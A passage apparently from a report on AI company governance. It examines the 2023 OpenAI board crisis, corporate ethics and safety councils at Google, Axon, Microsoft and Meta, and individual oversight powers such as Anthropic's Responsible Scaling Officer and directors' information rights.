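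The directors voted on 16 November to dismiss Altman, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a later reconstruction. They told him by video call at about noon California time the next day. Fan and Nguyen note in a Harvard law journal that Brockman took no part in the meeting. He learned of the decision on a separate call afterwards.

### Five days

On Friday OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. The board made Murati interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers.

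On Saturday the directors began to discuss bringing Altman back. They agreed in principle to resign, then let the deadline for a deal pass. That weekend they also considered merging with Anthropic. Sutskever remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors, especially Toner, were more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

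On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati wanted to rehire them both, but the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who became the second interim chief executive in three days.

On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. In an open letter, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

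Shear threatened to resign too unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Bret Taylor told staff that the new board consisted of Taylor as chair, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

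### Why the decision did not last

The best-supported explanation for the dismissal's reversal is the board's silence about its reasons. At one meeting, Murati and other executives told the directors to explain the dismissal or resign within 30 minutes, or the executives would quit. Shear, whom the directors had chosen as interim chief executive, could not get a satisfactory explanation either. Employees therefore had to decide whether to side with Altman, whom they knew, without being able to check the board's accusation against him.

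The directors may have found their reasons hard to explain. In testimony that Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial, Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, with no single act behind the decision. The memo also relied heavily on Murati's word. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked her claims with several of the people they concerned, because it hadn't occurred to him. Murati, whom the board had chosen as Altman's first replacement, then campaigned for his return. When Altman texted her while he was out of office to ask how things were going, she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, concluded that Murati's documents mostly confuse her own story.

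The evidence that employees signed to protect their equity is circumstantial. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Most employees with shares therefore had a financial reason to want Altman back, but that does not show how many signed for the money. Some may have signed out of loyalty, or because nearly everyone around them had. Toner later said that many feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his own equity.

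Microsoft's influence came from its computers as well as its money. In Fortune (2023), Jeremy Kahn judged that OpenAI was "entirely dependent" on Microsoft's data centres to train and run its models. Another Fortune (2023) article that day described withholding this computing power as Microsoft's biggest advantage over the board. There is good evidence that Microsoft could have withheld it, but none that it threatened to. Its job offer probably mattered more, because it made the employees' threat to leave credible. Microsoft had the computers that researchers would need to keep building large models.

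The vacant seats made the dismissal possible but also harder to defend. The board had no additional members with experience of running a company in a crisis, and Sutskever blamed the directors' inexperience for a rushed process. Under the 2016 bylaws, the same four people could have elected new directors by written consent just before or just after the dismissal. A few respected new directors might have reassured staff and investors, though candidates would have had to accept on very short notice.

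Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had three of the board's four votes after Sutskever changed sides, although his change is often treated as the moment the board lost. They could no longer act unanimously without a meeting, which they would have needed to do for quick decisions, and they had lost the support of the only director who worked at OpenAI. After Monday, the three outside directors were telling 770 employees that Altman was unfit to be chief executive, while Sutskever, who had made that case to them, was asking for Altman's return.

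### A valid power badly used, or no power at all?

A review by the law firm WilmerHale is the main support for the view that the directors had a valid power and used it badly. The new board hired the firm in December 2023, and its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

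WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not require removal, but the directors could remove him anyway because the 2016 bylaws let the board remove an officer "with or without cause". The review also has limits as evidence. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had both joined the board in the deal that reinstated Altman, though Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. OpenAI released only the summary, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence.

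Others agreed that the board had handled the dismissal badly. Governance experts told Fortune (2023) that OpenAI's governance was a mess, whether or not the directors were right about Altman. At the 2026 trial, witnesses accused the board of following bad legal advice. Experts who spoke to Atkins (2026) thought poor governance was a more likely cause.

The opposing view is that no board could have made the dismissal last. In June 2023, Altman had told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quotes this alongside the philosopher Toby Ord's reply, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." Kahn similarly argued that by relying on one company for most of its money and computing power, OpenAI had in effect handed over control, whatever its bylaws allowed.

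A slower process would have given the board a better case for dismissing Altman, but if Sutskever judged Altman correctly, the board might never have reached a vote. A full inquiry would have meant interviewing executives who might tell Altman, and advance notice to Microsoft would have given his allies time to organise. Sutskever kept the memo secret for that reason.

The board still had some power on Tuesday, when three directors had the votes to refuse a deal. Toner told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview covered by Fortune (2023), that a lawyer for OpenAI had warned her that the company might collapse and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately. That advice was doubtful, because a nonprofit director's duty is to the nonprofit's purpose, not to the survival of its business. According to Sutskever, when executives argued that destroying OpenAI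 would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that it could be consistent.

In principle she was right, and Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances. But in November 2023 the staff would probably have kept building the same technology at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control. If the board had refused to reinstate Altman, it would have kept him out of OpenAI without making AI development any safer.

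The board could therefore use its power only if enough staff stayed or if the directors had a reason grave enough to justify losing the company. Their vague charge about candour neither persuaded staff to stay nor justified that loss. Clear evidence that a chief executive was hiding a dangerous test result might divide the employees, and many might leave if he stayed, though nobody has tested that case. The four directors did win some concessions. Altman stayed off the board until March 2024, and D'Angelo kept his seat.

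### Was AI safety the reason?

WilmerHale found that the directors' decision to dismiss the chief executive arose from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Many people had assumed in November 2023 that the directors acted to stop something dangerous, but Toner said in December that the dismissal was about trust and not AI safety.

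She later put more emphasis on the reasons for the distrust. In 2024 she said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. She also testified that directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* reported this as part of a wider account of secrecy and resistance to oversight. Sutskever's memo included an allegation that Altman had misrepresented a colleague's opinion about OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed releases. Under questioning, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model involved, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through that review.

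These accounts differ more in emphasis than in substance. Some of the directors had stopped believing what Altman told them, including about safety, and this seems to be why the board dismissed him, rather than a belief that a particular model was unsafe. But a part-time board that cannot trust the chief executive's reports is unlikely to notice an unsafe model. WilmerHale's distinction between safety and trust accurately describes the directors' motive, but it makes the dispute look less relevant to safety than it was.

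People still disagree about whether Altman deserved the distrust. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and created "chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). RTÉ reported that Sutskever repeated in court his accusation that Altman had lied, and said he had spent about a year gathering evidence. Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury found for OpenAI in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle the question.

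### Who can dismiss the chief executive now

Since the restructuring of October 2025, the power to dismiss Altman has belonged in the first instance to the company's own board. Its bylaws require a two-thirds vote of the directors who are not employees. Before, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), from the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, attributes this account to an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as Musk's expert witness.

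Schizer calculated in May 2026 that Altman needed the support of only two other directors to keep his job. The board has grown since. If the company's current directors are the nine in the previous section's table, eight of them are not employees. Six of those eight must vote to dismiss him, so any three can block his dismissal.

The OpenAI Foundation could get around those three by using its power to replace the company's directors. If the Foundation's board decides this by ordinary majority, six of its eleven members are enough. Suppose only four of the eight want to dismiss Altman. They are two votes short on the company's board, but with Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who vote only at the Foundation, they have a majority there. They could replace the company directors who support Altman and have the new board dismiss him. The four directors of 2023 could likewise have removed opponents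 from the board before dismissing the chief executive.

A board that tried to dismiss the chief executive today would have some advantages over the 2023 board. It is larger, and several of its members have run big organisations. In March 2024 OpenAI also created an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers, which could give directors first-hand evidence of the kind Sutskever's memo lacked. But the new rules don't stop employees from leaving, and the financial pressure has grown. The outside directors of 2023 held no equity in OpenAI, whereas today's Foundation directors are responsible for the charity's stake in the company, which could lose much of its value if the staff walked out.

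The stated reason for a dismissal would also matter more than it did in 2023. If the company's directors dismissed Altman over a general loss of trust, which is how WilmerHale classified the 2023 decision, the rule that they consider only the mission on safety and security questions might not apply, in which case they would also have to weigh shareholders' losses. Directors who distrusted what he told them about safety would therefore have good reason to say so in the resolution.

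## The power to advise: outside ethics boards and internal safety councils

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman had the legal power to do it but too little support to make the decision last. Most advisory bodies can rely only on support. They can't choose directors, halt a release or dismiss anyone, and a company can usually ignore their advice without breaking any rule.

An advisory body has the best chance of influencing a company when managers show it a plan they haven't announced. The product is still easy to change then, because nobody has promised it to customers. Members who see a danger can put their reasons in writing. Executives may still reject the advice, but they can't claim that nobody warned them if the product later causes the harm the members described. A written warning should carry particular weight with directors, who have a duty of care.

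Members can also publish their advice if their agreement with the company allows it. Customers, employees and legislators can then ask why the company didn't follow it. Members can also resign publicly, which shows that people who knew the company's plans no longer want to be associated with them, but those who resign lose their access to the plans.

### Google's outside council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Walker (2019), who runs Google's global affairs division, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would consider difficult questions under the company's AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

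Google chose eight members:

- Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioural economist who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician
- Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information
- Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of Trumbull, a drone company
- Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank
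- De Kai, a researcher in language processing and machine learning

Acquisti soon declined his seat. On 1 April thousands of Google employees circulated a petition to remove James because of her comments about transgender people and immigration, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*. Gibbens's seat renewed earlier concerns about military uses of AI, as Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) noted. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google ended the council, saying it "can't function as we wanted".

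The council never gave advice, voted or disagreed over a product, and the dispute was entirely about its membership. Google had wanted "diverse perspectives", and a council drawn only from critics of the technology industry would have had less influence with conservatives in Washington. But many employees thought that by giving James a seat, Google was endorsing her opinions.

An advisory council depends much more on its reputation than a board of directors does, because a board's votes bind the company even when one of its members is unpopular. A dispute over one or two council members can therefore discredit the advice of the rest. Google's employees had no formal say in the appointments, yet they had more effect on the council than any of its members did. If Google had let staff or outside groups comment on a list of candidates, it might have heard the objections before committing itself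 publicly.

### Axon's board and its resignation

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for the police, had an AI ethics board for about three years. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) described the nine members who resigned as respected experts in technology, policing and privacy. Barry Friedman, who founded the Policing Project at New York University's law school, chaired the board.

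In spring 2022 Axon's AI ethics board considered a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would use a drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Knowing that Axon might go ahead anyway, the members also set out the controls a responsible trial would need. They had just begun to write a public report.

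On 2 June, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far larger plan to place armed drones in schools and other public places in advance, with AI-powered surveillance cameras to help activate them. Fortune (2022) reported that a drone could ram an attacker as a distraction if its Taser failed to stop them. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, argued that the only workable response to a mass shooter at the time was another person with a gun, and that the public should be able to discuss alternatives.

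The board learned of the announcement early enough to plead against it but too late to study the plan. Friedman later told The Markup (2023), "I begged Rick not to go public with the weaponized drone plan", and added that Axon's operating principles required the company to consult the board first. On 6 June nine of the twelve members resigned, saying they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner".

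Only eight members had voted against the small trial, so at least one of the nine who resigned must have voted for it. The resignations were therefore about more than whether police should ever use armed drones. The members had accepted that Axon could reject their advice, as it had before. This time Axon had also broken its promise to ask for advice and embraced the kind of constant surveillance they had warned against for years.

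#### What the resignations achieved

Axon halted the drone plan as the majority of its ethics board resigned. The resignations probably contributed, but their effect is hard to separate from the wider reaction to a proposal for armed drones in schools. Late in 2022 Axon set up a new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which comments on a limited number of products. By September 2023, according to The Markup, Axon had also bought a maker of military drones, and the members who had resigned were no longer there to comment on the purchase.

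As Schuett and colleagues noted, the resignations in effect ended the board, so the three members who stayed lost their influence too. A majority that resigns can therefore end the access of colleagues who would rather stay and argue from inside. Members have good reason to agree in advance on what would justify leaving. A good candidate is the company's failure to consult the board when it has a duty to, because this is easier to establish than a breach of ethics and because a board that the company doesn't consult has little access left to lose.

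Resignation works best as a threat, which is believable only if members could really leave. Outside advisers usually have other jobs, so they lose little by leaving, while members of an internal council risk their careers. Some employees still leave on principle. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several publicly said they had resigned over Google's April 2026 deal with the Pentagon. But a company of Google's size can replace a few employees far more easily than Axon could replace three-quarters of its ethics board.

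### Google DeepMind's internal councils

Google now relies mainly on internal bodies to review its models. Several have similar names but do different jobs. The table combines Google DeepMind's descriptions with Google's February *Progress Report* (2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

| Body | Who leads it or sits on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Google's description names nobody | Approves model releases |
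| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chairs Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice-president for responsibility | Reviews research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles and advises the teams |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist | Studies extreme risks and recommends safety measures |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board | Makes recommendations to the board and management on AGI's long-term risks and benefits |

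Google's Launch Review forum does more than advise. Under the company's normal process, a model needs the forum's approval, so a tie or a missing decision should hold the model back. But the forum is part of Google, and senior management could presumably overrule it or change its rules.

The two safety councils cover broader subjects and have weaker powers. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the Responsibility and Safety Council as a longstanding review group that works as a partner to research and product teams. This partnership may help the council hear about problems early, though a reviewer who helps design a project may find it harder to reject later. Legg's council, whose output Google DeepMind (2025) described as recommendations, works closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council.

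The AGI Futures Council is unusual because some of its members are directors of Alphabet. They can take what they learn on the council to the board, where they have votes, without going through the managers who would otherwise decide what directors hear. However, senior managers also sit on the council.

#### Who settles a disagreement?

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its policy on severe risks, defines Critical Capability Levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Before Google releases a model that has reached one of these levels, staff must write a safety case arguing that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and someone must then judge whether that argument is good enough.

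The governance section of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is one short paragraph. It refers to clearly allocated responsibilities and "escalation procedures" but doesn't name the person or group responsible. The framework also lets "the appropriate governance function" accept the risk of a small release to trusted testers without a full assessment, but doesn't identify that function. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomed the framework's earlier warning thresholds but objected that outsiders can't tell who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

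Google's internal rules may be much more precise than the public version. If so, Google could publish the order in which people decide without revealing anything useful to an attacker. OpenAI has published this order for its own decisions, so outsiders can see where Altman might overrule his Safety Advisory Group.

Koray Kavukcuoglu has run Google DeepMind since August 2026 and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Given these reporting lines, if the safety councils objected to a release that the Launch Review forum wanted to approve, the dispute would probably go to Kavukcuoglu, then to Pichai and in principle to Alphabet's board. Kavukcuoglu would therefore decide first, though he is also responsible for getting new models out on time. According to Axios, one important model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind schedule when he took over.

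#### The move to global affairs

In early September 2026, Google moved about 90 people who work on AI responsibility from DeepMind to its global affairs division, which had announced the 2019 council. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarised Wall Street Journal reporting. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that some staff feared the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

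The move may make it easier for the reviewers to criticise the laboratory's models, because they no longer report to its head. Banks keep their risk officers apart from their traders for the same reason. But global affairs handles lobbying and public policy, so the reviewers now report to a manager who wants to protect the company's reputation instead of one who wants to release models. Such a manager may take a public scandal very seriously but be less interested in a technical danger that no journalist has noticed. Away from the laboratory, the team may also lose the informal contacts that are an internal body's main advantage.

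The councils may also have changed. King co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council as vice-president for responsibility, and Google DeepMind's description of that council predates the reorganisation. The February report is firmer evidence for the Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council, though it too predates the change of leadership.

### Microsoft's reviews and the joint board with OpenAI

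Microsoft spreads the work across a review system instead of giving it to one prominent council. From July 2025 to June 2026, its staff supported more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses" and carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). The pre-release reviews alone come to about ten every working day. A senior council couldn't look closely at that many, so specialists must settle most cases and pass only a few upwards. The totals don't show how often a review changed or stopped a product.

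The most capable models go through a separate procedure. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) works in these steps:

1. Staff test a model for early signs of dangerous capabilities during training, after each main stage of training and before release.
2. If they find such signs, a deeper assessment rates each capability as a low, medium, high or critical risk.
3. A model with a high or critical rating gets further review and more safeguards.
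4. Staff test it again. Every rating must now be low or medium.
5. If Microsoft can't reduce a risk enough, it must pause development and release until it can.

The people who assign the ratings hold much of the power in this procedure. A medium rating lets a model through with ordinary safeguards, while a high one can stop it, so a manager in a hurry would gain more by disputing the rating than the final decision. Microsoft provides one protection by having experts who are independent of the model's developers, though still Microsoft employees, decide whether to bring in outside assessors.

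Microsoft explains in its guidance for customers that responsibility for AI starts with the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and passes down through the senior leaders. A dispute that the specialists couldn't settle would presumably go up through those leaders to Nadella for a final decision, unless the board of directors took it up. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, leads the responsible AI programme, but her title alone doesn't establish that she can veto a release.

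#### Two companies on one board

Microsoft also reviewed models with OpenAI, whose technology it sells. In its submission to the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board whose processes dated from 2021. The two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in other products. Models including GPT-4 went through this process.

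Neither company's managers can quietly dissolve a joint board, as they could an ordinary internal council. Each company also controls its own products. Microsoft could refuse to sell a model that OpenAI had released, and an OpenAI executive would find that harder to dismiss than an employee's memo. But both companies earned money from the same models, so they were likely to share a bias towards release. By the reasoning of the five-reviewer example, a second company therefore adds less than a second independent judgement would.

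When Ilya Sutskever testified, he could not confirm that a board, apparently the joint board, had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. He may have forgotten or not been involved, but if the company's most senior scientist could not confirm the review, it probably restrained few people there.

It is unclear whether the joint board still operates in late 2026, but Microsoft also examines OpenAI's models in its own pre-release review. That review covered every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). It takes place after OpenAI has decided that a model is ready, and Microsoft can use it to keep the model out of its own cloud but cannot stop OpenAI from releasing it elsewhere.

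### Could Meta's Oversight Board be a model for AI?

Meta's Oversight Board covers posts, not AI models. Meta must follow a panel's decision on a post, but it may refuse a panel's recommendation to change its general rules. Meta and SpaceX each have an ordinary board of directors that could legally overrule an internal council like DeepMind's, but this doesn't establish whether either company has such a council.

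Meta could probably accept this arrangement because the board's decisions on individual posts are binding but its recommendations on Meta's rules are not. Losing a case affects one post, while a binding ruling on the rules could affect billions of posts and a good deal of revenue. A decision to hold back a new AI model is much closer to a ruling on the rules. A developer that copied the Oversight Board exactly might therefore accept binding rulings on individual chatbot answers and keep every release decision for itself.

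Another obstacle is that understanding a model's dangers takes weeks of tests and access to confidential results, whereas anyone can look at a disputed post. A panel that reviewed models only after release would also be too late for any company that publishes its models' weights, because it can't recall them the way Meta can reverse a wrong decision about a post.

A developer could easily copy Meta's practice of funding its oversight board through a trust paid years in advance. It could also promise to answer every recommendation publicly. But the share of recommendations a company adopts would be a poor measure of the board's influence, because members can raise it by recommending only what managers already intend to do.

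An AI panel could also decide cases the way the Oversight Board does, if it had a narrow question to answer. The Board's panels apply published content rules to a particular post. An AI panel could rule on whether a developer had followed its own safety policy for a particular model, for example whether the evidence supports a medium rating under Microsoft's framework. A company might accept a binding answer to that question more readily than a general veto, since it would lose only when it had broken its own rules. But the company could respond by making those rules vaguer.

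### Respectability without restraint?

Critics call the worst use of advisory boards "ethics washing". A company appoints respected people, mentions them whenever someone questions a product, and does what it had already planned. Axon's experience gives this criticism some support. The company benefited from its board's reputation for three years, then bypassed the board on perhaps the most controversial product it had ever proposed.

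An advisory board can make a company less safe. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the ethics board to do it. If that board meets four times a year and sees only summaries, its reviews will be weaker than the assessments they replace.

The members who resigned from Axon's board gave the best evidence for the other side in their resignation statement. They credited the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products, persuading the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media, and promoting laws on licence plate readers. They also valued their "unparalleled view" of products the company was considering, which let them inform legislators and the public. Former members have an interest in seeing their influence as large, and Axon might have made some of these choices anyway, but people resigning in protest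 had little reason to flatter the company.

Defenders of advisory boards add that managers speak more freely to people who can't stop them. This is plausible for early ideas, since an engineer with a half-formed plan may welcome advice from outsiders but avoid showing the plan to a committee that could reject it. It is less convincing for a finished model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has delayed releases just by asking for more data, because managers have to answer if they want the committee to finish its review. An adviser can ask for the same data, but the release goes ahead whether or not anyone replies. The independent board committees promised in the White House accord should be closer to the OpenAI committee in their ability to get answers, since directors have a legal claim to company information.

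Advisers are therefore most useful when a company's plans are at an early stage, and least useful when it is deciding whether to release a dangerous model. But the company can choose not to show them its early plans unless it has a binding duty to consult them. A contract could leave a developer free to reject its advisers' recommendations but forbid it to announce or release certain products until the advisers had seen the plan, had a fixed time to respond and received a written answer from the developer. Under such a contract, Axon could still have chosen to build the drones, but it could not have announced them on 2 June without first giving Friedman's board time to explain its objections.

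## Powers held by one named person

Some people at AI developers can affect a decision alone because a rule gives them a power, right or duty that doesn't depend on anyone else's vote. By contrast, nine members of Axon's ethics board had to resign together before their objections carried much weight. A power to decide lets its holder make the choice. Sam Altman, for example, can accept or reject a recommendation to release a model. A power to block lets its holder stop what others want to do but not choose an alternative. A right to information lets its holder see documents or attend meetings. Someone with a duty to certify must sign a statement that something is true or meets a standard, and usually faces a penalty if the statement is false.

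All four powers exist at AI developers, but the duty to certify covers only financial accounts. The chief executives of listed companies, now including Anthropic's, must personally certify them. No developer is known to have an equivalent, legally backed certification of a model's safety.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, gives the final decision on catastrophic risks to two people. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

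The policy centers on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report assesses the dangers of the company's models and explains whether the models' benefits justify those dangers. Anthropic's experts draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The draft then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. These two "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is good enough and on any model development or release plans that depend on it.

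| | Ordinary Risk Report | Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals | Change to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Approves, with the officer | Approves, with the officer | Proposes, with the officer |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves, with the chief executive | Approves, with the chief executive | Proposes, with the chief executive |
| Board of directors | Hears of the decision afterwards | Must also approve | Approves |
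| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Hears of the decision afterwards | Must also approve | Advises the board |

The middle column covers what Anthropic calls marginal risk. Suppose a new model could help criminals break into hospital networks, but a rival already sells an equally capable one. Anthropic might argue that releasing its model would add little danger. If that argument plays a major role in the decision to release it, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

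The trustees' role is otherwise advisory, but they can vote on the Responsible Scaling Officer's decision if the argument about rivals plays a major role in it. This right is much weaker than their right to elect directors, which is in the company's charter, because the board can change the policy after only consulting the trust. The policy also leaves judgement calls about its interpretation to the officer, who therefore has a large say in whether the trustees get to vote on the officer's own decision.

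Most releases fall between Risk Reports. The officer's duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions", and the policy does not require the directors or trustees to review an ordinary release first.

#### If the two disagree

Anthropic's policy calls for approval from both the chief executive and the officer, but has no rule for a disagreement between them. The wording suggests that either can stop a release, which would in effect give the officer a veto. If the chief executive's opinion prevails instead, the officer is only an adviser.

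The policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer, how long the officer serves, or who can dismiss them. A chief executive who can replace the officer can get around the veto. However, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report and would probably notice if the officer left after a dispute about it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, took on the role around the time of the policy's October 2024 revision, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. The current policy doesn't name the holder. If Kaplan still holds the role, both people who approve Risk Reports belong to the group of seven founders that controls the Class F share. A co-founder is harder to push out than an ordinary employee and doesn't depend on the salary, but is also more likely to share the chief executive's blind spots.

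Anthropic's policy has included a Responsible Scaling Officer since its first version in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In that version, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. To apply that rule, the officer mostly had to establish facts. In February 2026, version 3.0 turned the strictest requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The chief executive and the officer now weigh risks against benefits with fewer fixed rules, which gives them more power and makes its misuse harder to prove.

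#### Checks on the two signatures

On 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the right to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, as the blog thesythesis.ai had claimed. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. However, Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving the report, and an ordinary report reaches the trustees only after the two executives have approved it. A critical review would therefore usually come too late to affect the decision it concerns, though it could affect the next one.

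One provision lets the officer force an external review of a Risk Report even if the chief executive doesn't want one. The review is compulsory if the report covers a model that has passed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the officer, the board and the trust can each declare that too much has been left out. Letting any one of them trigger a review makes sense because a needless review takes some time and money, while a needless halt could make a company lose its lead.

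Stopping a release requires much less agreement than starting one. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay, but the announcement doesn't establish whether he made the decision alone, with the officer or after a board vote. Any of these would have been enough under the policy.

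### Does any overseer have a personal veto?

No published rule lets a single member of any of the six developers' oversight bodies veto a release alone. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer come closest to having that power, but they are managers, and the oversight bodies exist to check managers. The California Attorney General's memorandum gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a release, but gives its chair no additional power.

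The only known personal power of a director concerned money. If Yasmin Razavi, the investors' director before Anthropic's listing, did not approve certain issues of new stock, such as a new employee share plan, the charter's protections for existing investors took effect, as loops found. The board could still issue the stock by majority vote, so withholding her approval made the decision more expensive but could not stop it. Investors negotiated this right to protect their share of the company, and nobody seems to have obtained a similar right to protect the public.

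Companies have an obvious reason to refuse such a veto if it is permanent, since in the earlier example, letting any one of five reviewers block a release stopped 41% of safe releases. That reason is weaker if the veto lasts only until a committee can meet.

### What one person can find out

Under Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, any director may examine the company's books and records, without colleagues' support, for a purpose reasonably related to their role as a director. If the company refuses, the Court of Chancery can order it to comply, and the company has to prove that the director's purpose is improper.

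An Anthropic director who suspects that management's summary of a model's safety tests leaves out a bad result can ask for the full test report, and the other six directors can't vote to refuse. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Court of Chancery held that a company generally can't use legal privilege to hide advice given to the board from one of its directors. But the board can openly form a special committee without that director and take advice there, or stop sharing advice once the director has clearly become an opponent. The right to information is also slow to enforce, and even a fast court case may not finish in the days before a release.

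Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, can't use this right at the operating company because he is not one of its directors. The California Attorney General obtained a substitute in the memorandum, which names Kolter as the committee's first chair under the new structure and gives the chair "full observation rights" at every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The chair also receives everything the company regularly sends its directors, plus anything else it sends them about safety and security. Kolter's successor as chair will have the same rights.

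Kolter can hear how directors who also sit on his committee talk about a launch when investors' money is at stake. The one large gap in his access is that he is entitled only to what the board receives, whereas a director can ask for records that managers never showed the board. If staff had not reported the suspicious activity of June 2026 to the directors, attending their meetings would not have alerted him to it.

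A lone trustee at Anthropic is probably less able than either of them to get information from the company. The agreement that lets trustees request it is with the trust, which acts by majority, so one trustee may have to persuade two others first.

### What a lone dissenter can do

A director or trustee who loses a vote can first ask for the minutes to record the dissent and the reasons for it. This takes little effort and gives a later court, regulator or board evidence that someone identified the danger. The record is most useful when it includes a specific claim that colleagues can check, such as that the company tested the safeguards only in English.

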